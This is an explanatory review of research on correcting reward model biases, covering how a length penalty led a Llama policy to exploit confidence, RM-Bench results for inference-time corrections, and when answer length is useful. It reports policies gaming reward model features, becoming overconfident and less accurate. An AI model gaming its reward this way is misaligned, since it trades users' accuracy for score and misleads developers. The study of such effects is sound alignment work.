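*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single feature can make a policy exploit a different one, because the two biases may have been offsetting each other. In an invented example, a blunt answer and a hedged one are equally accurate, but the hedged one is 40 words longer. A reward model adds 0.5 points for confidence and 1 point per 100 words, so the blunt answer leads by only 0.1. If a developer removes the length bonus, the blunt answer's lead grows to 0.5. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by 2.7 before the correction and by 148 after it.

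To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

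It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy. Short answers leave less room to work things out, so accuracy could fall even without a shift toward confidence. The other Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Fein and colleagues audited already penalized long correct answers. If this one does too, the researchers added a length penalty to a reward model that did not favor length. They tested only one policy size and one reward model size, so the effect of size is unknown.

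Changes to data can have the same side effect. Zhang and colleagues compared an 8B reward model before and after other researchers trained it on data designed to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The data didn't target formatting, so this result doesn't test ties or counterexamples chosen to reduce formatting biases. Ties that differ in many features should be less prone to this side effect, because they discourage reliance on all of those features at once.

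*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the true quality of every response in the set is known, because the trained policy will write different ones. The paper recommends optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. None of the 30 published corrections it surveys had enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

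### When length is part of the answer

A correction can also remove length where it was useful. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared several corrections that require no retraining. One subtracts a fixed amount per character. Another estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend. These are their results on RM-Bench:

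| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, uncorrected | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| 2B, length trend removed | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| 7B, uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| 7B, fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| 7B, length trend removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| 70B, uncorrected | 92.8% | 52.4% | 75.0% |

Removing the trend made the 2B model about equally accurate on both parts. The same correction overshot on the 7B model, which then scored 80.1% on the hard part but only 59.6% on the easy part, and its overall accuracy did not improve. The hard-part score alone would have made the correction look very successful. The 70B model was barely better than the uncorrected 7B model on the hard part, a much smaller advantage than in the Qwen2.5 comparison. These three models come from different developers and had different training data, so the table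 is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

The trade-off carried over to policies. Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label data for an 8B Llama policy and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to a reference. With labels from the 2B model, the fixed penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. With labels from the uncorrected 70B model, the adjusted rate was 40.6% and the unadjusted rate was 49.6%. Whether the small corrected model is better than the large uncorrected one therefore depends on how much of the preference for longer answers is legitimate.

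In mathematics, some of a solution's length is useful. *CoLD* (2025), a study of reward models that score the steps of a solution, found that a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making them more accurate, and sometimes made them less accurate. The penalty probably removed useful steps along with redundant ones. Fein and colleagues therefore aim for a reward model that has no preference for longer or shorter answers when correctness is the same, rather than one that ignores length altogether.

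Data can express that distinction more easily than a penalty can, because the prompt is part of every pair. Two correct answers of different lengths are a tie if the user asked for the capital of Peru. But labeling them as a tie when the user asked for a one-sentence summary or a detailed lesson plan would teach the model to ignore the request.
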